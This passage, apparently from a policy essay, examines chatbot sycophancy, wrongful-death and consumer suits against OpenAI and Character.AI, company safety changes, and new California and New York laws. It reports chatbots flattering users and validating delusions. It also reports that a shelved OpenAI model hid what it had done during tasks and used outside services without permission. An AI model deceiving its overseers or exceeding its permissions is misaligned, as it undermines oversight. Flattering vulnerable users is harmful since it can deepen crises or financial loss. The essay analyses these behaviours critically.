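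A company can consistently claim to be a speaker while denying that it meant to hurt the woman, just as a newspaper can intend to publish an article without intending to harm any reader. The company may not need to be a speaker for First Amendment protection, because the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive information even from foreign governments, which have no First Amendment rights. That argument fits the users who campaigned for GPT-4o better than it fits the woman, because she received the speech and is suing over it.

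Plaintiffs try to avoid the dispute by suing over design. According to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, a court that rejected Meta's post-trial arguments distinguished harm caused by a platform's design features from harm caused by its content. That distinction is harder to apply to sycophancy, which consists of words, than to infinite scrolling, which keeps people online whatever they are reading. To decide whether a chatbot agreed inappropriately, a jury has to judge what it should have said about a particular plan or belief. Plaintiffs can reduce the problem by relying on how the model responds to good and bad plans in general, but they still have to connect that pattern to the sentence that harmed them.

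*AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (Lyons, 2026) argues that many chatbot outputs deserve First Amendment protection, but that courts can still impose liability for categories of speech the amendment doesn't cover. Fraud is one such category, so a free-speech defence would probably not defeat a plaintiff who can prove that someone at the company knowingly deceived her. The defence matters most against plaintiffs who can prove only carelessness.

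### What the lawsuits have decided so far

Many of these disputes first reach a judge through a challenge to the complaint, called a demurrer in California and a motion to dismiss in federal court. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would make a valid claim. A plaintiff who survives the challenge can gather evidence and perhaps go to trial.

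A defamation suit can survive a motion to dismiss and still fail, as *Walters v. OpenAI* did in Georgia. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued after ChatGPT generated false accusations about him. The court refused to dismiss his suit in January 2024 but ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. According to OpenAI's lawyers at Gibson Dunn, the judge found that Walters had proved neither negligence nor knowing or reckless falsehood, partly because the company had worked hard to reduce errors and warn users about them. Google faces a similar suit from the activist Robby Starbuck, which a judge allowed to continue in July 2026, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports.

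The main suits over psychological harm and consumer deception have reached these stages:

| Suit | Filed | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | October 2024 | Settled in January 2026, after the judge let most claims proceed |
| Raine v. OpenAI | August 2025 | Pending among the coordinated California cases |
| Other coordinated California cases | From November 2025 | Pending in San Francisco |
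| Soelberg estate v. OpenAI | 29 December 2025 | Judge refused to halt the federal case on 13 April 2026 |
| Florida v. OpenAI and Sam Altman | June 2026 | Pending |
| Suits by eight other states | 14 October 2026 | Pending |

No court has found a chatbot company liable in any of them. The Garcia case settled, so no appeals court will review Conway's ruling, and other judges can follow her reasoning or ignore it.

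Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts and gave him dangerous information. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the parents treat the lack of effective safeguards as a design defect and argue that his death was foreseeable because of how ChatGPT reinforced his thoughts. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that the chatbot caused his death and accused him of misusing it.

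Five of the eight suits in the original request for coordination are over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In the other three, Allan Brooks, Jacob Irwin and Hannah Madden are suing over their own injuries. The plaintiffs' lawyers allege that OpenAI fostered dependency through a combination of features, including persistent memory, a human-like manner, constant availability and "heightened sycophancy". This broadens the design claim but complicates causation, because a jury may have to decide how much of the harm came from flattery and how much from the chatbot's constant availability.

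The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought together 12 suits on 3 February. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raine family and the bank representing the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her, opposed it. The judge barred further challenges to the complaints until a coordination judge took over. By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated suits, and whether ChatGPT is a product was still a central question, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on a demurrer in the coordinated cases yet.

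One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, introduced dark ideas unprompted, and did not end the conversation or alert anyone when he expressed suicidal thoughts. His father said the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

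If those allegations are right, the chatbot was steering Mathias rather than agreeing with what he already believed. He died about two months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o, so his family can't rely only on that model's reputation for flattery. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced the suit in October together with claims by Mariah Hill and Garrett Works. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that a North Carolina couple are also suing Google over their 13-year-old daughter's use of Gemini on a school laptop.

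Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. His estate is suing OpenAI in federal court over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT fed his paranoia and presented him, in words quoted by Courthouse News, as "a warrior with divine purpose". Her estate is suing in state court over her death. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal case because it overlaps with the state case. He refused, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve every issue, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). His ruling was about which court should hear the dispute, and he didn't decide whether ChatGPT was defective or had caused any harm.

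Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects the complaint to be a model for other plaintiffs and to show legislators what they might prohibit, whether or not Florida wins. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed in October with separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. As Bernard and Hendrix explain, the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, and of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". Their examples of harm include encouraging delusions, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice.

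The states avoid much of the trouble that private plaintiffs face because they concentrate on what OpenAI told the public. Consumer-protection statutes generally cover services as well as products. Section 230 doesn't protect a company's own advertising, and neither does the First Amendment if the advertising is misleading. The states will still have to show that OpenAI's statements were specific enough to mislead anyone, because courts usually dismiss vague boasts as sales talk. "Trustworthy" may be too vague on its own, but a parent might reasonably rely on an age rating of 12+.

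## How companies have responded to reported harm

Companies haven't waited for the courts to decide whether they are liable. Some have changed their products, and a few have settled.

A company can respond to harm by admitting a fault in the product, changing the product, compensating people, or accepting legal responsibility. The company in the business-plan case might announce that its chatbot overpraises plans, retrain it, repay the woman's savings, or concede in court that it owes her the money. It can do any one of these without the others. For example, it could repay her without agreeing that the chatbot was faulty, or retrain the chatbot while its lawyers deny that the old version hurt anyone.

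| Company | Admitted a fault | Changed the product | Compensated people | Accepted legal responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, about the April 2025 update and about safeguards in long conversations | Yes, repeatedly | No known settlement with the families suing it | No |
| Character.AI | No, though it acknowledged "questions" about teenagers' use | Yes, it ended back-and-forth chats for under-18s | Settled five cases on undisclosed terms | No |
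| Google, as a defendant in those five cases | No | Character.AI made the changes | Joined the settlements | No |

### OpenAI after the first wrongful-death suit

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, and the company published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) the same day. The post refers to "recent heartbreaking cases" but not to the lawsuit.

In it, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training can weaken as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might give someone a hotline number when they first mention suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. The company described this as a general weakness and didn't say whether it had affected Adam.

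One of the post's examples resembles the manic version of the woman's case. A user who hasn't slept for two nights tells ChatGPT that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI said that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and, by exploring the idea with curiosity, "could subtly reinforce it". The company promised an update that would make ChatGPT explain the risk and recommend rest.

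Sycophancy got less attention. OpenAI listed it among the problems it was still working on and said that GPT-5, ChatGPT's new default model, had reduced it, but did not say by how much.

OpenAI kept some of its promises quickly. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, it promised to introduce parental controls within a month and to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In September, it released the parental controls and began testing the system that switches between models. The testing drew strong reactions from people who used GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system decides message by message whether to switch, that a switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will say which model is active if asked.

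Choosing a model separately for each message could fail the manic woman. "I'm in a manic episode" would probably trigger a switch to another model, but her next message, about whether to sign the lease, might go back to the one that calls her plan brilliant.

### How OpenAI measured the improvement

OpenAI updated the default model on 3 October and published its results later that month in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company had written detailed guides to good and bad replies for conversations that show signs of psychosis or mania, involve suicide or self-harm, or suggest that someone is too attached to the chatbot. It had trained the model on these guides and checked how often the model's replies fell short of them. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, rating the model's or giving advice.

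OpenAI's main claim was that such replies had become 65 to 80% less common in ChatGPT's live traffic. The company also asked clinicians to compare models and ran automated tests, and the three methods produced quite different results.

| Type of conversation | Clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o | Live traffic, against August's GPT-5 | Automated test, against August's GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% fewer bad replies | 65% fewer | 89% fewer (pass rate up from 27% to 92%) |
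| Suicide and self-harm | 52% fewer | 65% fewer | 61% fewer (77% to 91%) |
| Emotional reliance | 42% fewer | About 80% fewer | 94% fewer (50% to 97%) |

The clinicians saw the smallest gains, even though their baseline, GPT-4o, should have been easier to improve on. OpenAI says GPT-4o handled mental health emergencies worse than GPT-5 did at its launch in August. The methods used different conversations, which may explain some of the gap. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows that language models did the automated grading, and their scores may have been too high. The grading may also have favored exactly what the model had been trained to do, because OpenAI used the same guides to train and score it. The clinicians' ratings are imprecise too, since the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

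The automated tests probably exaggerate the progress for another reason. OpenAI explains in the addendum that it built the new tests around cases its existing models handled badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model and a new one each fail in 100 of 1,000 conversations, and that 40 of those failures are the same. A test made from the old model's 100 failures would score the old model at 0% and the new one at 60%, although neither is better overall. This effect could explain part of a rise from 27% to 92%, but probably not all of it.

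The live-traffic figure avoids that problem, but OpenAI gave it only as a relative reduction. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%, and the difference matters a great deal with so many vulnerable users. OpenAI also did not report what happened to the users. A psychiatrist can judge that a reply is sensible without knowing whether the person who read it went to bed, called a friend or got better.

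The post contains no figure for sycophancy. The closest it comes is a rule that ChatGPT should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be related to mental or emotional distress. That rule could help the manic woman, but it does little for the healthy woman, who has an ordinary plan and no symptoms.

OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests it runs on new models, a change that would have been useful before the April update.

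Even the replies OpenAI chose as good examples drew criticism. In one, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT recommends spending time with people, then asks what makes talking to it feel easier or better. Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that ChatGPT was asking for a compliment from someone who was becoming dependent on it.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

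OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after protests had brought it back. OpenAI (2026) justified the decision by saying that newer models now had the personality and creative skills users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The company admitted no fault and didn't mention sycophancy, delusions or the lawsuits, so the retirement is poor evidence that OpenAI had decided the model was dangerous.

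The figure of 0.1% makes GPT-4o sound less used than it was. If it refers to all of ChatGPT's users, who numbered more than 800 million a week, it comes to at least 800,000 people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that some users made their own replacements. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the model remained available to developers through the company's API. Keeping it there would be odd if OpenAI had retired GPT-4o for harming people, but it makes sense if the reason was low demand.

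In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses" and described new settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Warmth seems fairly harmless, judging by Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but enthusiasm is riskier for someone whose chatbot already calls a flawed plan brilliant.

### New safeguards in 2026 and an outside test

In 2026 OpenAI concentrated on emergencies and teenagers. As promised in *An update on our mental health-related work*, it launched a feature that lets adults name a friend or relative whom it may notify if its software and trained reviewers find signs of serious danger. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the feature as optional, so it protects only people who thought to set it up while they were well.

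In May OpenAI also described "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. They cover self-harm and harm to others. A user who mentions a manic episode on Monday and asks on Thursday about quitting her job fits neither category, so the summaries may not help her.

By October, OpenAI was testing new models much more thoroughly than it had in April 2025. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists a set of questions called MentalHealthBench and tests in which a simulated user tries to get bad replies from the model, though these are still OpenAI's tests of its own products.

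On 18 August 2026, OpenAI introduced a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families, tested them independently for the report *ChatGPT for Teens*. Testers posed as teenagers and sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after it. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a referral to help.

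| What the reply did | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Recommended a specific kind of health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to any professional help | 77% | 74% |
| Suggested involving a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

In replies to prompts about mania, hotline mentions fell from 25% to zero. These figures don't prove that the replies got worse overall, since a nearby parent may help a manic teenager more than a hotline would, and the clinicians who reviewed the replies judged much of the content sound. But the replies also became less urgent, and questions about the user's safety almost disappeared.

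In one exchange that resembles sycophancy, a tester described going three days without sleep, hearing voices and receiving secret messages, then wrote "i was joking lol" and asked ChatGPT to forget it. A careful listener would have been more worried by the retraction, but ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from its memory, while still recommending that the tester talk to an adult.

The parental alerts performed worst. Testers linked more than a dozen new accounts to parent accounts and held conversations of up to an hour that included explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent received an alert. OpenAI responded that alerts start working about three hours after a parent and child link their accounts. Common Sense Media found that some of the accounts had been linked for longer than that.

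The organisation rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. Its test can't confirm or refute OpenAI's claim of a 65 to 80% improvement, because it covered teenagers' accounts and mostly counted referrals. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teenage settings may not have caused every difference. Still, a parent who had read only OpenAI's announcements would have expected the alerts to work.

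### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of how it had behaved in tests, but sycophancy wasn't among the reasons the company gave. The cancellation is therefore not clear evidence that OpenAI had become more cautious about flattery since the April 2025 update, which it launched despite its testers' doubts.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked for (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, explains that the model tried to hide what it had or hadn't done during a task and used outside services without permission. Kanchwala (2026), in *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*, reports that it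 did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authority and one of reporting its actions.

Chatbots mislead users when they falsely report that a job is finished and when they falsely praise a business plan, but customers hate the false reports and often enjoy the praise. OpenAI has shown that it will give up a release date over a fault that would have annoyed its customers, but it hasn't yet had to show that it would do the same over a fault they like.

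### Character.AI's settlements and limits on minors

Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, made a more drastic change. In October 2025 it stopped under-18s from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. The change followed several suicides and testimony by parents in Congress, according to Axios' *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). The company acknowledged "questions that have been raised" about how teenagers use the technology, which is not an admission that its app had hurt any of them.

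In January 2026, Character.AI settled the case brought by Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, and four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The company's two founders and Google were also parties to the agreement (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The founders had worked at Google before they started Character.AI, and later returned (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the dispute (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

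The settlement terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much anyone paid. A settlement is also weak evidence of fault. A company that expects to win may still settle to avoid the cost of a trial and the publication of its internal messages, and a family with a strong case may settle to avoid years of appeals.

In a joint statement nearly a week later, Character.AI and the families' lawyers credited the company with "innovative and decisive steps" on teen safety and said they would keep working together. The same lawyers had accused Character.AI of failing to protect children, so the statement reads more like part of the settlement than an independent assessment of the product.

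Ending these chats removes the risk for teenagers who are honest about their age. It does not make the chatbots any less flattering, and adults can still use them.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Anthropic says it made Claude Sonnet 5 less sycophantic. The claim is easier to believe because the company also reported a drawback, a slight rise in needlessly discouraging replies. Anthropic and OpenAI have also tested each other's models. Competitors have little reason to be lenient, but Anthropic told VentureBeat that it wanted to find the most worrying things the models might attempt, not measure how often they would do so in real use.

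Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta compared 14 models, and their study is among the best evidence about sycophancy that any company has published. But it doesn't show how Meta treats customers in distress. Common Sense Media assessed Meta AI and found that the chatbot's safety systems regularly failed teenagers in crisis and missed clear signs of self-harm.

Common Sense Media (2025) worked with a laboratory at Stanford Medicine to test ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI. All four had become better at responding to explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but they consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions that affect young people. In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) judged xAI's chatbot Grok unsafe for teenagers, mainly because it was bad at identifying teenage users and often produced sexual or violent material.

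These companies seem to have made the most progress on suicide risk, which was the easiest danger to recognise and drew the worst publicity. A chatbot can look for the word "suicide", but it has more difficulty detecting that a user is becoming more excited each night, and even more detecting that a user's budget underestimates the rent.

### Whether companies optimise for engagement

Most people in the three-week study preferred sycophantic chatbots to more balanced ones, so a company that wants customers to come back has a reason to tolerate flattery. The plaintiffs in the lawsuits make a stronger claim, that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people hooked.

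In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three weeks before the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI said that its goal wasn't to hold people's attention, and that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users had done what they came for. But it also said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

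People return to flattering products as well as useful ones. In a count of daily users, someone who comes back every night for praise looks the same as someone who comes back because ChatGPT fixed a spreadsheet. In a hypothetical trial, 60% of people who get a candid version might return the next day, compared with 63% of those who get a flattering one. The flattering version would look better, but the figures wouldn't show why. The company would have to ask people some time later whether the advice had been good.

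Other evidence supports the charge. OpenAI launched the April update after a trial in which users were more likely to come back every day. Feedback from paying customers who complained about losing GPT-4o shaped the personality of the next models. Common Sense Media found invitations to keep chatting throughout its tests, even in crisis conversations. When a tester played a teenager who saw personal meaning in coincidences, the chatbot replied, "You can keep talking with me about what you're noticing."

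The same testers posed as a teenager who had not slept for four days and was hearing voices. Deep into the conversation, ChatGPT asked which of two replies the teenager preferred. Someone in that state is likely to choose the reply that agrees with them. If OpenAI trains on such preference data, people in crisis help determine how the chatbot treats others in crisis.

ChatGPT also carries advertising now. Longer chats cost OpenAI more when the user pays a fixed monthly fee, but they may earn it more when the user sees advertisements. The denials of August 2025 came before OpenAI had that incentive to prolong chats.

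Companies have given up engagement when they could have kept it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o despite a campaign by some of its most devoted users, and Character.AI turned away teenagers who wanted to keep talking. ChatGPT also suggests breaks during long sessions, although Common Sense Media's testers saw only two such reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts on teenagers' accounts. Safety measures don't always make chatbots less popular. In OpenAI's internal tests of its safety summaries, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them.

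This evidence supports the criticism that OpenAI treats return visits as a sign of success and that flattery can produce them, but it doesn't establish a plan to make people dependent. A company that measures success by return visits will drift towards flattery unless it has a separate test that can stop a launch.

### Whether a later repair shows earlier fault

American courts mostly don't treat a safety improvement made after someone gets hurt as an admission of fault. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a later safety measure to prove negligence, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The main purpose is to let companies fix dangers without fearing that the repair will lose them the lawsuit. The English judge Baron Bramwell gave another reason in 1869, when he argued that the world getting wiser as it gets older doesn't mean it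 was foolish before.

The rule has exceptions. If OpenAI argued that it couldn't have made ChatGPT safer without ruining it, a plaintiff could use the October 2025 update to show that this was possible.

California's version of the rule is narrower. It bars evidence of later repairs to prove negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's supreme court held that it doesn't apply to strict liability. The plaintiff blamed his accident on a vehicle's aluminium gearbox, and the jury could hear that the manufacturer had later switched to iron. The court thought a mass producer was unlikely to leave a defect in place, and risk more injuries and lawsuits, just to keep a repair out of evidence. The families in the coordinated California cases may therefore be able to cite the October update as evidence of a design defect, while the Soelberg estate, in federal court, probably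 can't.

The rule covers only what a company does after the injury. It could keep evidence that OpenAI withdrew the April update out of the Raine family's negligence claim, but not out of Allan Brooks's, because his conversations with ChatGPT came after the withdrawal.

Many courts also distinguish a repair from a statement about what went wrong, though they disagree about where to draw the line. So OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations may hurt it more in court than the parental controls it promised in the same post. A similar federal rule stops plaintiffs from using a settlement to prove the settled claim was valid.

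People outside court can fairly consider how quickly a company fixed a problem. OpenAI released the October update seven weeks after the version of GPT-5 it used for comparison, though work on the update may have started earlier. If the company could improve replies to manic users that much once it had written down what a good reply looked like, then before October it had probably lacked attention to the problem more than the technology to fix it. That supports the complaint that OpenAI should have started sooner, especially after its May post about flattery and mental health. But it doesn't show that the company knew in April what its clinicians had taught it by October.

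## What statutes already require of chatbot companies

Companies made many of those changes before any statute required them. Legislators have since written rules, most of which apply whether or not a company meant any harm. In the United States, however, the main duties towards adults begin when a user talks about suicide or self-harm, and the rules that mention flattery protect people under 18. Neither covers the woman with the business plan, who is an adult and never mentions suicide.

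### The first companion-chatbot laws

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243) on 13 October 2025. New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*.

SB 243 covers chatbots that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Coverage depends on what the chatbot can do, not on how the company markets it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, ChatGPT and Gemini can meet this definition.

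New York's definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025), is narrower. It covers only systems designed to simulate a human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The law also excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. A company that sells its chatbot mainly as a tool for work could argue that the law doesn't apply, even if many customers confide in the chatbot.

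New York and California both require chatbot companies to have a protocol for suicidal users. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, companies must make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. In California, the protocol must also aim to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and companies must publish the protocol's details. From July 2027, they must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

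New York also requires a notice that the user is talking to an AI, at the start of each session and every three hours, the Rockland County Business Journal reports. SB 243 requires one only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, but a company must give users it knows are minors a reminder every three hours and suggest a break. Neither notice would help the woman much, because she already knows she is talking to a program but doesn't know that it praises bad plans too.

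Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, without proving intent. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general. The woman would have no claim under either law, because a company can comply with both while its chatbot calls her plan brilliant every night. Telling the chatbot that she is manic wouldn't change this, because that isn't an expression of suicidal thoughts.

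### California's rule on flattering minors

Two newer laws deal with flattery directly. California's governor signed one of them, Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), from 1 July 2027 a company that lets under-18s use its companion chatbot must take reasonable measures to stop it from "using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support, or claiming to understand them because of a special relationship.

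The default settings for minors must turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and limit use to an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Turning off memory may also reduce flattery, since personalisation tends to make chatbots more agreeable.

Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children, including foreseeable financial harm. If this rule had applied in April 2025, OpenAI would probably have had to assess the GPT-4o update before launching it. The assessment must also consider severe psychological harm, but only if it would be foreseeable for "a reasonable child". A company could read that phrase as permission to ignore unusually vulnerable children, such as a teenager with bipolar disorder.

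Suppose the woman were 17 and had put her savings into the business. If the company had failed to take reasonable measures against flattery and this cost her more than $1,000, she could sue for the loss. That is better protection than ordinary negligence law gives her for purely financial harm, but it would end when she turned 18. She would still have to show which measures the company failed to take, because a single gushing reply doesn't break the rule.

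Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A company can reduce the penalty, but not escape liability, by showing that it meant no harm.

According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the June draft defined sycophancy as validating what a user prefers or wants "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". Because the draft included "or effect", prosecutors would not have had to prove a plan to keep children hooked, but they would still have had to connect the flattery with engagement. Under the final wording, they only have to consider the praise and its context.

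The final wording also doesn't cover all sycophancy. A chatbot that calmly agrees with a boy that his neighbours are spying on him is being sycophantic without praising him. The draft might have missed this case too, because the boy's fear is a belief, not a preference or a desire.

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's rules for known minors. The deletion has no delayed start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, like most Californian statutes, but the duties that replace those rules begin six months later. In the meantime, neither law appears to require a chatbot to remind a known minor to take a break.

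### New York's ban on flattery and sycophancy

New York's governor signed the State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers almost any generative AI system that holds a conversation, with exceptions for customer service and narrow business tools. The law bars companies from offering minors twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature, including output that engages in "flattery or sycophancy".

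The law doesn't define either word. It also lacks California's qualifiers, "excessive" and "reasonable measures", so on a literal reading one flattering reply to a teenager is a violation. A court doesn't have to find that the company intended to flatter anyone. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, damages, and an order to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. The text gives users no right of their own to sue.

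Another of the twelve features is design that is deceptive about the chatbot being a machine. Under the law, output is deceptive to minors if it has the "capacity or tendency to deceive" them, including those who are "credulous and unthinking". A company can therefore break this rule without meaning to mislead anyone.

The ban applies even when a company doesn't know a user's age. The company may offer the listed features only after using an approved method to establish that the user isn't a minor, and a user's own claim to be an adult isn't enough. In New York, the company would therefore have to check the woman's age before offering her a chatbot that flatters.

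Some of the other bans could make chatbots less careful. One bars chatbots from using information about a minor's mental health that they learned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. If a 17-year-old mentions a manic episode on Monday and asks on Thursday whether to leave school, the chatbot can't take Monday's message into account, even to urge her to wait. California's law avoids this problem because its limits on memory exempt information needed for the child's safety.

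New York also bans replies framed as the chatbot's personal opinions. A chatbot may break the law by saying "I think your rent figure is too low" instead of "similar shops rent for twice that", which is legal. Developers can train a model to prefer the second phrasing, but they will have to make sure it doesn't become more reluctant to criticise.

### Objections to the state laws

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, and asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Telling a nervous student that her essay is good may be flattery or accurate feedback, depending on the essay. With $25,000 at stake each time, a cautious company might train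 its chatbot to praise nothing. Experts also disagree about whether softened feedback is sycophantic, so a company can't find a settled answer in the research.

In California, business groups led by the state Chamber of Commerce called the June draft of Adam's Law too prescriptive and burdensome. The trade group TechNet said the draft overlapped with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network said it would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. The final law partly addressed these complaints by removing the overlapping rules for minors and exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from independent audits until 2032.

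OpenAI supported the final version of Adam's Law, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). The company had earlier proposed a ballot measure on the same subject with Common Sense Media. The advocacy group Children Now said that measure had many loopholes, and the sponsors put it on hold. OpenAI's support for the law is some evidence that its rules are workable, but a large company may also find an expensive rule easier to comply with than its smaller competitors do.

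When a child's threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, a company can comply with the statute by either notifying a linked parent or connecting the child directly to a crisis helpline, so a family that relies on the alerts may not get one. Lecher describes a stricter rule, writing that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He feared it could lead to a total ban on minors' use of these products. Civil-liberties groups raised a similar concern about a social media law that he signed on the same day as Adam's Law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that the social media law's broad definition of addictive features would cut young people off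 from essential information. Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, objected that Adam's Law was too narrow and asked the legislature to protect users of every age.

The bans on flattery may also be hard to defend under the First Amendment. The Assembly committee's staff argued that the draft mostly dealt with a narrow range of "abhorrent content" that would probably make a human adult liable if they said it to a child. That reasonably describes the rules about sexual material and encouraging suicide, but it doesn't fit flattery, since a teacher who overpraises a pupil's essay breaks no law. The states would therefore have to rely more on the argument that nobody is expressing anything when a model flatters, or on special reasons for protecting children from machines that flatter them constantly.

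### Other states and Congress

By July 2026, 12 states had passed some form of chatbot safety law, most recently Hawaii, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Most state and federal proposals in 2025 focused on transparency, safety protocols and protecting young people, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. The woman is not young, knows she is talking to an AI and isn't in the kind of crisis that the protocols address.

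Two bills introduced in the US Senate in autumn 2025 would create national rules. The GUARD Act, as introduced, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. It would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it encourages suicide. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. It would help the woman more than the GUARD Act would, because it isn't limited to minors or to suicide, and it would settle whether a chatbot is a product.

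Levy reported in late October 2026 that Congress had done little to regulate AI and that President Trump had warned states against regulating it themselves. For now, American users' protection therefore depends heavily on which state they live in.

### The European Union's ban on manipulation

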